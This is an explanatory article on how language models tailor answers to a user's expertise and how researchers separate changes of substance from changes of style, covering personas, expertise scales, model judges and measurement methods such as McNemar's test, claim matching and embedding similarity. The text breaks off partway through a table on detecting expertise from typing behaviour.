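# Tailoring Language-Model Answers to a User's Expertise: Substance, Style and Model Evaluators

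## What does it mean to tailor an answer to a user's expertise?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and it writes the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tailoring an answer to a user's expertise means changing it to suit how much the user already knows about the subject of the question. A pharmacist and a school pupil who ask about the same drug may get answers that differ in length and vocabulary, and also in which facts they include.

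A user's expertise varies by topic. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a doctoral student in computer science who asks about quantum computing and knows the right term for it but is still a novice in physics.

Developers already build tailoring into products and test for it. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT for students that uses questions about the student's skill and its memory of earlier chats to set the level of a lesson. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), one theme in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health, covers whether a model's language and depth of explanation suit a layperson or a health professional.

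### How the level reaches the model

A model can adapt to a user's expertise only if its input gives some sign of it. In the simplest case, the user states it. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, studied this case by putting a short self-description before each of a set of questions about quitting smoking. One description began "I'm a 40-year-old pulmonologist", and another introduced an office manager of the same age with no medical background. An identically worded question about how to quit followed each description.

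When the user gives no such introduction, the model has to infer their level from the question. Vocabulary is a weak clue because, as Park, Tark and Gong (2026) point out in *ExPerT*, experts may simplify a question to save time, while novices may use technical terms they don't fully understand. Their system therefore also uses typing behavior, such as hesitations and corrections on technical words. Cao and Huang instead have the model question the user before answering, because they found that its guesses from the question alone tended to change from one run to the next. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes a brief example in which a user wants to get better at drawing and the assistant asks whether they are a beginner or have been drawing for a while.

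The level can also be given in a system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer writes and the user does not normally see. Study mode uses instructions of this kind, as did the user study by Park and colleagues. Each participant in that study picked a level from a list before sending a question, and the software inserted it into the system prompt with an instruction never to mention it in the answer. This instruction was meant to keep the ratings fair, because participants compared a tailored answer with an ordinary one and were not supposed to know which was which.

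How the model gets information about the user's expertise affects what an experiment measures. A sentence like the pulmonologist's doesn't tell the model to adapt, so the result shows the model's default behaviour, whereas a system prompt that demands adaptation tests how the model carries out an instruction.

### User personas and assigned personas

Researchers use "persona" for two kinds of description in a prompt. A user persona describes the person asking, while an assigned persona gives the model a role, as when a prompt opens with "You are a pulmonologist". In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) divide the research into role-playing, which uses assigned personas, and personalisation, which uses user personas. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the user's persona an "inquiry persona" and note that earlier work had mostly dealt with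 assigned roles.

Tailoring concerns only user personas, which describe the person asking. These are easy to confuse with personas assigned to the model because the same words can appear in both. Telling a model to act as a lung specialist may change how it answers everyone, while telling it that a lung specialist is asking should, at most, change how it talks to that reader.

A user persona rarely describes only expertise. The pulmonologist in the smoking study has also smoked secretly for many years, and the office manager smokes a pack a day. Yousefi and colleagues therefore treat their twelve personas as twelve scenarios and do not attribute a difference between any two to expertise alone. Akpinar and colleagues tie their personas more closely to the subject of each question. For a question about where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the user might be a high school student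 with a science fair project, a graduate student writing a thesis on the field, or a medical historian who has published books on it.

### The scale from novice to expert

Several of these studies grade expertise in five steps. The best-known five-step scale comes from research on how people learn skills. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a report for the United States Air Force, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued that beginners follow abstract rules and gradually come to rely on concrete experience instead. They drew on pilots' accounts, a study of chess players and an ethnographer's record of learning to play jazz.

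Their original stages were novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Language-model researchers use the names given in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004): novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. In driving, for example, a novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number, and an advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver on a bend considers the speed and the road surface, then works out what to do. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide whether to brake, while an expert lifts off the accelerator without having to decide.

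Cao and Huang use the Dreyfus stages directly. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale but does not cite the Dreyfus model. Its levels, which Park and colleagues adopted, are novice, beginner, intermediate, proficient and expert. A novice knows little or nothing about the topic and may ask vague questions or start from wrong assumptions. A beginner asks basic questions that a definition or an example can answer. An intermediate user has learned some terms but can't yet apply them in new situations, as a proficient user can. An expert understands the field deeply and uses its specialised terms and references.

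The Dreyfus stages describe how someone performs a skill, whereas Palta and colleagues use a similar scale to grade how much someone seems to know, based on their chat messages. The two can differ, since a highly skilled surgeon might write a clumsy question about statistics.

The five steps are also less distinct than their names suggest. When Palta and colleagues checked a model's labels against their own reading of conversations, they used three classes instead of five, because the human labellers found five very hard to tell apart. "Little or no familiarity" and "little prior knowledge", for example, describe much the same person. A contrast between novice and expert is therefore more reliable than one between neighbouring steps.

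### What designers tell the model each level wants

A label such as "novice" is not enough by itself to specify what a model should write, so designers add a description. Park and colleagues' system prompt has a paragraph for each level. According to the prompt, novices benefit most from "simple, concrete explanations" that stick to the essential ideas. Beginners need definitions and step-by-step guidance, and intermediate users need help connecting ideas. Proficient users should get concise explanations that are rich in concepts, while experts expect "dense, information-rich responses that prioritize conceptual rigor, accuracy, and originality".

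The prompt makes accuracy a priority only in its paragraph on experts. Park and colleagues surely did not intend novices to get inaccurate answers, but the prompt doesn't list the facts that every reader should receive, and it leaves the meaning of "unnecessary complexity" up to the model.

Cao and Huang's list of features goes further. In their list, novices require short answers that explain basic concepts in plain, jargon-free language. Experts expect dense, telegraphic prose that puts the conclusion first, leaves technical terms unexplained and omits "all foundational scaffolding". Novices and experts both get brief answers here, so length alone is a poor sign of which reader a text was written for.

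These descriptions are assumptions about readers, but they have some basis. Park and colleagues point to the expertise reversal effect, a finding from educational research that teaching methods which help novices can hinder experts. Cao and Huang reason from the Dreyfus model, but the fact that an expert driver brakes by intuition does not show that an expert reader wants terse prose. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also had a different aim. They wanted course designers to know a student's stage so that they could move the student on to the next one, and they warned against aids that improve performance now but hold up later progress. An answer that suits a novice might be such an aid. Whether readers do better with tailored answers has to be tested in experiments such as the user study by Park and colleagues.

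### Substance and style

The substance of an answer is the claims, recommendations and warnings it contains, and whether they are correct. Its style is how it expresses them, including vocabulary, sentence structure, length, tone and layout.

A user might ask, "Can I clean the bath with bleach and vinegar together?" A reply for a beginner might be, "No. Together they give off chlorine, a poisonous gas that can damage your lungs. Use one, rinse it away with plenty of water, and only then use the other." A reply for a chemist might be, "No. Acidifying hypochlorite liberates chlorine; rinse thoroughly between products." The verdict, the named gas and the advice to rinse are the same in both, so the replies differ mostly in style.

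Small edits would make the two versions differ in substance. If only the chemist's version allowed the mixture in a well-ventilated room, the two readers would get different safety advice. Simplifying can also change the substance. "Never mix bleach with anything" is easy to remember but false, since people routinely dilute bleach with water.

There is little dispute that an answer should be correct whatever the user's expertise. Akpinar and colleagues argue that a model may fit its phrasing and complexity to the user, but its factual content should stay the same whoever asks. OpenAI's Model Spec requires the assistant to ensure its factual claims are correct, and that passage makes no exception for the reader's level.

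Omissions and explanations are harder to classify. The chemist's reply above leaves out that chlorine is poisonous, and the beginner's reply leaves out the hypochlorite. Strictly, each omission changes the content and would show up in a count of facts, but a chemist doesn't need to be told that chlorine is poisonous. The definition in the beginner's reply also adds a claim, but only to make the word "chlorine" useful.

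Cao and Huang list such omissions as good service to experts. Yousefi and colleagues are more cautious about medical advice and propose a factual floor, a set of core facts that every user should receive when relevant, whatever their apparent age or expertise. Tone, vocabulary and framing can still vary. In their smoking study, the floor includes the names of approved medications, so a pulmonologist would receive them despite presumably knowing them already.

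The argument for leaving such things out is that repetition wastes an expert's time and can bury the part the expert needed. But it is uncertain what the reader knows. A stated profession may not cover the topic, a model may have inferred the level wrongly, and a reader who lacks a fact can't notice that it is missing. At least in medicine, omission is also the more serious error, because a redundant sentence takes a few seconds to skip while a missing warning can do harm. This supports always including a minimum of safety information, but it is a much weaker argument for defining every term in a reply to a specialist.

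A floor still allows advice to differ between users. The prompt that Yousefi and colleagues wrote makes an exception for pregnant users, to whom the model should not recommend nicotine replacement or prescription drugs. Unlike knowing more pharmacology, being pregnant changes which advice is right.

### Models as evaluators

Much of this research uses another language model, called a model evaluator or judge, to score tailored answers. The evaluator receives the question, the answer, a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria), and often a description of the user.

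A judge can score answers one at a time. Cao and Huang had GPT-5 rate each answer's factual accuracy from one to five on each of four criteria, such as whether the core answer and the details were correct. A smaller model, given a list of concepts the user did and did not know, played the user and rated how understandable each answer was, based on its clarity, fit to the user's level, completeness and accessibility. Completeness concerns substance and the others mostly concern style, so an average of the four can rise because either substance or style improved.

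Judges can also compare answers in pairs. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), which studies personalisation in general, used GPT-4o mini to compare generic answers with personalised ones. It shuffled their order because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first.

The same study lists the reasons for using a model to rate answers: it is cheap, consistent with itself and able to handle large numbers of answers. Scale matters a lot here because Akpinar and colleagues drew on more than 4,000 questions and tested six models with several kinds of persona, which would be a lot for paid human raters to read.

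Researchers check model judges against people. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench uses a single model, GPT-4.1, to grade answers, and that its makers compared those grades with physicians' judgements. In *The Severance Problem* (2026), a model judge scored each answer on its own against a fixed rubric. Two people then saw pairs of those answers and picked the one that showed a given trait more strongly. They picked the answer the judge had scored higher in 194 of 200 cases. The judge and the people therefore agreed closely on which answer had more of a trait, but the comparison didn't test whether the trait helps the reader.

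One of Akpinar and colleagues' rubrics measures whether the complexity of an answer matches the user's expertise. They deliberately withheld the correct answer from the judge because they wanted to record features of the text regardless of correctness, so a wrong answer at the right level passes that rubric. *APM* (2026), a study of personalised style, adds that a judge's personalisation score can rise when a model merely writes as if it knew the user, even if it has no information about them.

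Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether a reply that changes with the user's apparent expertise changes in substance or only in style. The second is whether a tailored reply that a judge prefers helps the reader more or just looks tailored.

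## How is a change of content told apart from a change of wording?

Two answers to the same question almost always differ in wording, even when the same user asks twice. To tell whether tailoring has changed the substance, researchers need measures that ignore phrasing, and separate measures for changes in style. Most current measures mix substance and style to some degree.

### Accuracy against a known answer

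The simplest test of substance is whether the answer is right. This test only works for questions whose correct answer is the same for everyone, so Akpinar and colleagues kept a question only if two automatic classifiers both labelled it objective. This removed 191 of 1,000 biomedical questions. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, a model extracted the answer from each reply and a program compared it with the answer key.

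Because the same questions go to the model with and without a user persona, the results come in pairs. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for such data, uses only the pairs in which one reply is right and the other wrong. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right without the persona and wrong with it, and let c be the number that change the other way. The test statistic is

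(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If the persona makes no difference, changes in the two directions are equally likely and the statistic should be small. (When b and c add up to fewer than about 25, statisticians use an exact version of the test instead.)

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once with "I'm new to this subject" added and once without. The addition turns 60 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by three percentage points. The statistic is (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10, and chance would produce a value at least that large less than twice in a thousand tests. If 300 answers went from right to wrong and 270 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by the same three points, but the statistic would be only 1.6. Chance would produce a value at least that large about one time in five.

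The test detects only a net change, so if 300 answers got worse and 300 got better, the statistic would be zero. Running the test many times also produces some false alarms. Akpinar and colleagues' main comparison covers five sets of questions, six models and two types of persona, which makes 60 tests. About three of those would be significant at the usual 5% level even if personas had no effect.

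Accuracy also measures only whether a reply's verdict is correct. Two correct replies get the same score even if only one contains a warning, and a refusal counts as an error just as a false statement does. Open questions, such as how to quit smoking, have no single right answer to compare a reply with.

### Counting facts by keyword

For open questions, researchers can list the facts that a good answer should contain and count how many appear. In their audit of smoking advice, Yousefi and colleagues did this with regular expressions, which are search patterns that match a word and its variants. Their list has seven categories: nicotine replacement, prescription medication, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, quit lines and stopping "cold turkey". An answer gets one point for each category it mentions, regardless of how much it says about it.

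The method takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and uses patterns that anyone can inspect. It detects large omissions, such as an answer that never mentions medication. However, it misses any fact that isn't on the list, and it gives a false statement about a listed drug the same point as a true one.

A keyword search also cannot distinguish a recommendation from a warning. Yousefi and colleagues encountered this problem with their prompt's exception for pregnant users. Five of the six models still named the cessation drugs, but did so to advise against them. For one model, the program recorded a drug name in 90% of these answers, and the researchers had to read the replies to find out that they were mostly warnings. If a beginner's answer said "ask about varenicline" and an expert's said "avoid varenicline", the two would score the same on this item despite giving opposite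 advice.

Dense expert prose causes a different error, in which an answer seems to contain fewer facts than it does. The telegraphic answers that Cao and Huang recommend for experts may express a listed fact in words that the search patterns don't include. For example, a search for "varenicline" and its brand name would miss "a nicotinic partial agonist", which a pulmonologist would recognise as the same drug.

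Yousefi and colleagues considered this explanation when answers to experts scored lower than answers to novices. They argue against it for the two Claude models, where the difference was largest, because both groups received answers of about the same length. If experts had received the same facts in compressed form, their answers should have been shorter. That is some evidence, but an answer of the same length can still use terms that the patterns miss. The researchers acknowledge that people would have to read and score the answers to settle the matter.

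### Splitting answers into claims

A more flexible method uses a language model to break each answer into single claims and match them by meaning. "Bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine" and "acidifying hypochlorite liberates chlorine" share only the word "chlorine", but a good matcher would pair them. This method needs no list of facts prepared in advance, and it can tell a recommendation from a warning because each claim is a full statement.

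Models can reliably split text into separate claims, at least in some settings. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 long answers. Only one claim misstated the original, and 13 others were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text.

Faithful claims can still be too coarse. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the system treated a statement with several parts as a single unit, then accepted all of it on evidence for only some of the parts. This matters for expert answers, which tend to pack several facts into a sentence. "Combine a patch with a short-acting form, titrated to cravings" contains at least two pieces of advice. If the splitter turns it into one claim but turns a beginner's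 version, spread over three sentences, into three claims, the expert appears to have received less. A splitter may do well on one kind of answer and badly on the other, so a hand check should cover expert and beginner answers separately.

### The evaluator of Salemi and colleagues

The most developed version of claim matching, *ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025), gives separate verdicts on content and style. It scores existing pieces of personalised writing and is unrelated to the system of the same name by Park and colleagues, which writes tailored answers.

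The evaluator compares a generated text with a reference text that the user actually wrote. It works in three steps, all carried out by a language model:

1. The model divides each text into "aspects", which are single topics or points. It gives each aspect a title and a description, and lists the sentences that support it as evidence.
2. For every aspect of one text, the model looks through all the aspects of the other and picks the best match, or "none".
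3. For each matched pair, the model decides whether the evidence agrees in content. A separate prompt asks whether it agrees in writing style. Both verdicts are yes or no, and the model has to give a reason for each.

A user of the evaluator can score the content verdict alone, the style verdict alone, or a combination such as the average of the two. An aspect with no match scores zero. Recall is the average score over the aspects of the reference text, so it falls when the generated text leaves something out. Precision is the average over the aspects of the generated text, and it falls when that text adds something. The final score combines them:

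F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

To compare the evaluator with human judgement, Salemi and colleagues showed people two generated texts and the reference, and asked which text was closer to the reference in content and style. Three annotators judged each of 100 cases, and the majority decided. The researchers chose only cases on which the automatic measures disagreed, so these were harder than average. Guessing between the two texts would match the majority about half the time.

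| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU and METEOR (word overlap) | 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.50 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.59 |
| G-Eval (one overall score from a model) | 0.69 |
| Salemi and colleagues, style only | 0.62 |
| Salemi and colleagues, content only | 0.71 |
| Salemi and colleagues, average of both | 0.74 |

Word overlap did no better than guessing. The new evaluator beat G-Eval by five cases in 100, which could be chance. The result also depends on the model used, since agreement fell to 0.64 with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

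The style-only and content-only figures are based on people's overall choices, and people did not rate style by itself. The 0.62 for style only therefore measures how well style alone predicts an overall preference, not how accurately the model recognises a change of style.

The evaluator must be adapted before it can compare answers for users with different expertise. Salemi and colleagues tested it on abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, where the user's own text can serve as the reference. Someone who asks whether to mix bleach and vinegar has written no such text. A researcher could instead use the answer given to a beginner as the reference and score the answer given to an expert against it, though they did not test this.

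The two bleach replies from the previous section show how this might work. Suppose the model finds four aspects in the beginner's reply (don't mix them, chlorine forms, chlorine harms the lungs, rinse in between) and three in the chemist's, which omits the harm to the lungs. If all three matched pairs agree in content and none in style, recall for content is 3/4, precision is 3/3 and F is 0.86, and the style score is zero. These scores would fairly describe two replies that say nearly the same thing in different registers.

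But the style score depends partly on content. If the chemist's reply used the beginner's plain style throughout but still left out the lungs, its style score would be 0.86 instead of 1, because the missing aspect counts as zero. To study style on its own, a researcher would have to count style verdicts only for matched pairs.

### Readability formulas and word counts

Other measures ignore content altogether. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling that a reader needs:

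grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Long sentences and long words raise the grade, but their meaning doesn't affect it. Changing "No" to "Yes" at the start of the bleach reply would make the advice dangerous without changing the grade. A difference in grade therefore shows that the wording has changed, but not that the substance has stayed the same.

The formula is also a weak measure of how easy a text is to read. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight formulas with human ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular in their field, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best formula, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, reached 0.37. Five language models also rated the summaries, and their ratings had correlations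 of between 0.45 and 0.56 with the human ones.

People gave one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, while most of the readability formulas put it at college level or above. The formulas penalised the long medical term and did not account for the explanation beside it, "a very serious lung disease". Good answers for beginners often contain such explanations. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found, across five collections of texts, that measures based on language models agreed better with people's judgements than formulas did. The highest correlation was 0.73, so these measures also make many mistakes.

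Word counts are harder to misinterpret because they measure only length. They are most useful with a count of facts, which shows whether an answer with fewer facts is also shorter. Researchers can also count phrases that signal tone. Yousefi and colleagues searched for 20 phrases that hedge or defer and 10 that send the user to a doctor or another authority. Some phrases, such as "see your doctor", are on both lists. These are as much a matter of substance as of style, because telling someone to see a doctor is advice.

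### Similarity of sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should give arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align, and a value of 1 means that they point the same way. Researchers can use it to compare thousands of answers quickly without a list of facts.

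*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether models give different facts to different people. The researchers asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, on behalf of 100 personas drawn to resemble the US population. Similarity between answers to different personas, which they call factual consistency, averaged 0.86, and individual models scored from 0.67 to 0.91.

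But embeddings also respond to wording, sometimes far more strongly than to facts. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took short texts and made two versions of each. One was a near-copy with a single fact changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and the other was a faithful rewrite in a different style. On 8,327 test cases, the embedding model gave the near-copies an average similarity of 0.99 to the original and the faithful rewrites 0.83. It scored the near-copy as more similar than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases.

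The test was severe because the rewrites were, on average, about five times as long as the originals. This difference in length caused part of the gap, but the altered copies also scored higher on average among the shortest rewrites. Adeola used one small embedding model, and extra training raised its rate of correct choices from 0.42% to 29%. But *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar error with a different embedding model. Two nearly identical sentences about grants had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

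A measure of substance for tailored answers should do nearly the opposite. Rewriting an answer for a beginner can lower the score even when every fact is intact, while reversing a safety warning may barely change it. An average of 0.86 between personas therefore doesn't show how many facts changed. Banyas and colleagues also measured the overlap in named entities, such as people, places and organisations. That overlap is closer to a measure of content, but two sentences can mention the same organisation and make opposite claims about it.

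### Rubric scores from a judge

A model judge can record features that no formula captures. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, a model judge labelled the language of each reply as basic, moderate or advanced. It also recorded whether the reply used lists or headings, gave examples, cited sources, acknowledged its limits and suited the persona's expertise and interests, and whether it relied on stereotypes. The researchers then compared the share of replies with each label across personas.

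Separate labels are more informative than a single quality score because they show what changed. Some labels still cover both substance and style. An acknowledged limit makes a claim about the world as well as making the tone more cautious, and an added example may introduce a new fact. None of these labels shows whether two replies state the same facts.

The judge in this study was given the persona along with the reply. It needs the persona for the items on expertise and interests, but the persona could bias its rating of language complexity. After reading "distinguished professor", for example, the judge might call a sentence advanced that it would otherwise call moderate. Hiding the persona while the judge labels the language would remove this source of bias.

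### Run-to-run variation as the baseline

Even a perfect measure of content would find differences between two answers to the same user, because a model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini sometimes answered an identical prompt differently even at temperature zero, with an average word overlap of 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was new and the overlap fell below 0.52.

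An invented example shows how to allow for this. A beginner and an expert both ask how to keep their online accounts safe, and the beginner asks twice. A model splits the three answers into claims:

| Claim | Beginner, run 1 | Beginner, run 2 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use long passwords | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use a different one for each account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn on two-step login | Yes | Yes | Yes |
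| Keep passwords in a password manager | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoid names and birthdays | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never tell a caller your password | Yes | No | No |
| Check whether your password has leaked | No | Yes | No |
| Hardware keys resist phishing | No | No | Yes |
| Change a password only after a suspected breach | No | No | Yes |

The overlap of two answers (their Jaccard index) is the number of claims they share divided by the number of distinct claims across the two. The beginner's first answer has six claims and the expert's has five, and three of these are shared. That makes eight distinct claims, so the overlap is 3/8, or 0.375.

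An overlap of 0.375 overstates the persona's effect if it is read on its own, because it suggests that the persona changed more than 60% of the content. The beginner's two answers, with six claims each and five in common, have an overlap of only 5/7, or 0.71, so some of the difference would probably have appeared if the same beginner had asked again. Only the drop from 0.71 to 0.375, about 0.34, can be attributed to the persona.

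A real study would need more runs. Five answers for each reader would give 25 beginner-expert pairs, plus ten pairs among each reader's own answers. The expert's own pairs matter because expert answers may vary more or less than beginner answers. Length also affects the overlap, which would have been only 0.83 even if all five of the expert's claims had been among the beginner's six. And because the index gives every claim the same weight, it doesn't measure whether the missing claims were essential, so a factual floor needs a separate check.

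Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) made this calculation with real answers in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*. They asked for product recommendations, such as the best software for managing customers, on behalf of ten personas, including a solo founder and a purchasing executive. They ran each combination of persona, question and model ten times. Depending on the model, the overlap between the brands recommended to different personas was 0.22 to 0.35, but the overlap between repeated runs for the same persona was also only 0.42 to 0.51. They therefore attribute a drop of 0.12 to 0.20 to the persona. The two overlaps aren't exactly comparable, because the same-persona figure compares two sets of five runs, while the different-persona figure uses all ten.

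Run-to-run variation matters more when a study looks at single answers than when it looks at averages. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), nine models answered 497 prompts five times each. The estimated value of an answer to an average user varied about as much between repeats of one prompt (0.56 on the study's scale) as it did because some models suit some prompts better than others (0.54). So one answer is a poor guide to how a model usually handles a prompt. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) averaged over many answers from GPT-5.2, and found that the variation between runs was 5 to 18 times smaller than the differences between the cues that told the model who was asking. A striking difference between one answer to a beginner and one to an expert is therefore weak evidence, but the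 same difference averaged over hundreds of questions is much stronger.

### Personas that differ in more than expertise

A drop below the baseline shows that something in the persona changed the answer, but the cause may not be expertise. The personas in the smoking study also differ in age, job and smoking history. If the lung specialist's answer leaves out the health risks of smoking, the model may have responded to the claimed expertise, the job or the years of secret smoking. More runs would make the difference more certain, but would not show which of these caused it.

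Yousefi and colleagues propose holding the other attributes fixed. For example, two personas could both be 40-year-old office managers who have smoked a pack a day for 15 years, where one has read the clinical literature and the other knows nothing about it. Jack and colleagues kept the phrasing fixed by putting every persona into the same "I'm a ..." sentence, so that only the description varied. That makes the comparison fair, but the result might still depend on the sentence chosen. A careful study would therefore express the same level of expertise in several ways and check that the answers change in the same direction each time.

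## Do models recognise a user's level and adjust to it?

When users don't state their level, a model has to infer it and then adjust its answer to match. If it fails at either step, the reader gets an unsuitable answer.

### Conversations with Copilot

Palta and colleagues conducted the largest study of ordinary use, sampling conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot from June 2024. They kept English conversations with at least two turns on each side and dropped topics, such as travel, where expertise matters little. This left 25,033 conversations, about half of them on creative writing or programming.

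GPT-4-Turbo then gave each conversation three labels on the five-step scale. It used only the user's messages to label the user's expertise, and only the chatbot's messages to label the chatbot's expertise and guess the user's level.

| Whose level | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Proficient | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 63.9% | 12.6% | 16.7% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| User, guessed from the chatbot's side | 25.7% | 14.7% | 37.2% | 21.3% | 1.1% |
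| Chatbot | 17.3% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 34.9% | 42.4% |

The chatbot was classified as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations, but an expert can still adjust to a reader, as a doctor does when explaining asthma to a child. The guessed level is closer to a measure of tailoring, because it depends on how much knowledge the answers assume. It was higher than the user's own level in 57.4% of conversations, lower in 4.23%, and the same in about 38%.

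The chatbot may therefore have written answers that were too advanced for most people. But nearly two-thirds of users have the lowest label, so any wrong guess about their level must be too high. This would produce some of the imbalance even if GPT-4-Turbo's errors were random.

The table also allows a rough check of whether the chatbot's answers followed the user's level. If the user labels and the guessed labels were paired at random, with the same percentages as in the table, the guess would be too high in about 59% of conversations, too low in 16% and right in 26%. The actual guesses were right more often and too low far less often, so the answers did follow the user's level to some extent. The topic could explain part of this, because proficient and expert users were more common in technical subjects such as programming, where answers tend to be technical whoever asks.

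Three of the researchers checked only a small part of the model's labelling. They labelled 150 conversations themselves, using the three classes mentioned earlier, and agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. The model labelled about three-quarters of users as novices or beginners, so someone who called every user a beginner might have agreed with it about as often.

Models also produced two of the three measures of user experience. GPT-4 scored each conversation from −100 to 100 based on signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and a similar classifier labelled tasks as simple or complex. The third measure was the number of words the user wrote.

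Users were less satisfied when their level was above the chatbot's, and the average satisfaction score was negative once the gap reached one step. This gap explained 11% of the variation in satisfaction, and underestimating the user explained 3%. The gap made almost no difference for simple tasks (a correlation of −0.04 with satisfaction) but mattered more for complex ones (−0.29). Users at every level seemed happiest with a proficient or expert chatbot, yet they wrote more when it answered near their own level.

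Palta and colleagues call these results correlational, since nobody experimentally varied the chatbot's level. Mistakes on a hard task may both make the chatbot look less expert and annoy the user. Mathematics and logic was the only subject with a negative average satisfaction score, which fits that explanation. The labelling could also create a link by itself, because GPT-4 models judged users' expertise and satisfaction from the same messages, and a user who corrects the chatbot looks both knowledgeable and dissatisfied.

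### How much one question reveals

Each Copilot conversation contains at least two user messages, but a chatbot has only one when it writes its first answer. Cao and Huang tested whether one message is enough to judge the user's expertise. They took 50 questions from each of two exam collections: MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects, and ARC-MCAS, which comes from school science tests in Massachusetts. They had GPT-4o assign the person asking each question to one of the five Dreyfus levels or answer "unknown", and repeated this five times per question.

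An exam question has no real asker, so there is no correct level. The test measures only whether the guess stays the same, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement between runs, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Method | Kappa, MMLU-Pro | "Unknown" | Kappa, ARC-MCAS | "Unknown" |
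|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.41 | 28% | 0.31 | 83% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.28 | 26% | 0.70 | 90% |
| Request with examples (ExpertPrompting) | 0.36 | 26% | 0.72 | 94% |
| Majority vote over several guesses | 0.85 | 32% | 0.75 | 87% |

The high values among these can be misleading, because kappa treats "unknown" as a category like any other. Suppose a model answers "unknown" in all five runs for 47 questions and "novice" in all five runs for the other three. Its kappa is 1, although it has named a level for only 6% of the questions. ExpertPrompting named a level equally rarely on the school science questions, in only about 15 of its 250 guesses. Majority voting also raises agreement, because it averages away the changes that the test is meant to detect.

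Abstaining is often the right response, because a question about photosynthesis could come from a pupil or from the teacher writing the test. GPT-4o's results on MMLU-Pro with the plain request are more worrying. It named a level 72% of the time but often didn't name the same one in another run.

Cao and Huang's remedy is a system, PASSING, that asks users an average of 1.2 questions before it answers, to find out what they know and how they reason about the subject. The researchers developed its questioning strategies through practice conversations with simulated users. For the evaluation, GPT-4o mini simulated new users, each with an assigned level. PASSING, running on GPT-4o, identified the level correctly for 77% of users on MMLU-Pro and 87% on ARC-MCAS. With the plain request, the figures were 16% and 20%, no better than picking one of the five levels at random.

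Ten graduate students then took the place of the simulated users, and accuracy was 69% and 77%. But each student was acting out a level assigned by the researchers, with a description, sample replies and a list of concepts to know. The descriptions came from the Dreyfus model, which is also the basis of the scheme PASSING uses to assess replies. The results therefore show that the system can identify a level that someone acts out according to the system's own definitions. A real novice who overrates their knowledge, or an expert who refuses to be quizzed, could be much harder to place.

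The large gain in detection also had little effect on how understandable the simulated users found the answers. Their average rating rose from 3.69 to 3.83 out of 5 on MMLU-Pro and from 3.67 to 3.87 on ARC-MCAS. Either the answers didn't change much with the level, or the ratings didn't reflect the change.

### Typing behaviour and message history

Park and colleagues look for more evidence of a user's level in the way people type. In their study, 40 students of chemistry, computer science or business asked a total of 1,270 questions. Software recorded how long each key stayed down, the gaps between keys, deletions and typing speed, and summarised these for each word. GPT-4.1 received the question, this summary and ten other questions from the same student, each labelled with the level the student had reported.

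The researchers score the levels from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert) and measure the average distance between the guess and the user's self-reported level.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| IDL, the best earlier method tested | 1.162 |
| Always "novice" (calculated from the label counts) | 0.95 |
| Typing only | 0.790 |
| Question text only | 0.488 |
| Text and typing | 0.398 |

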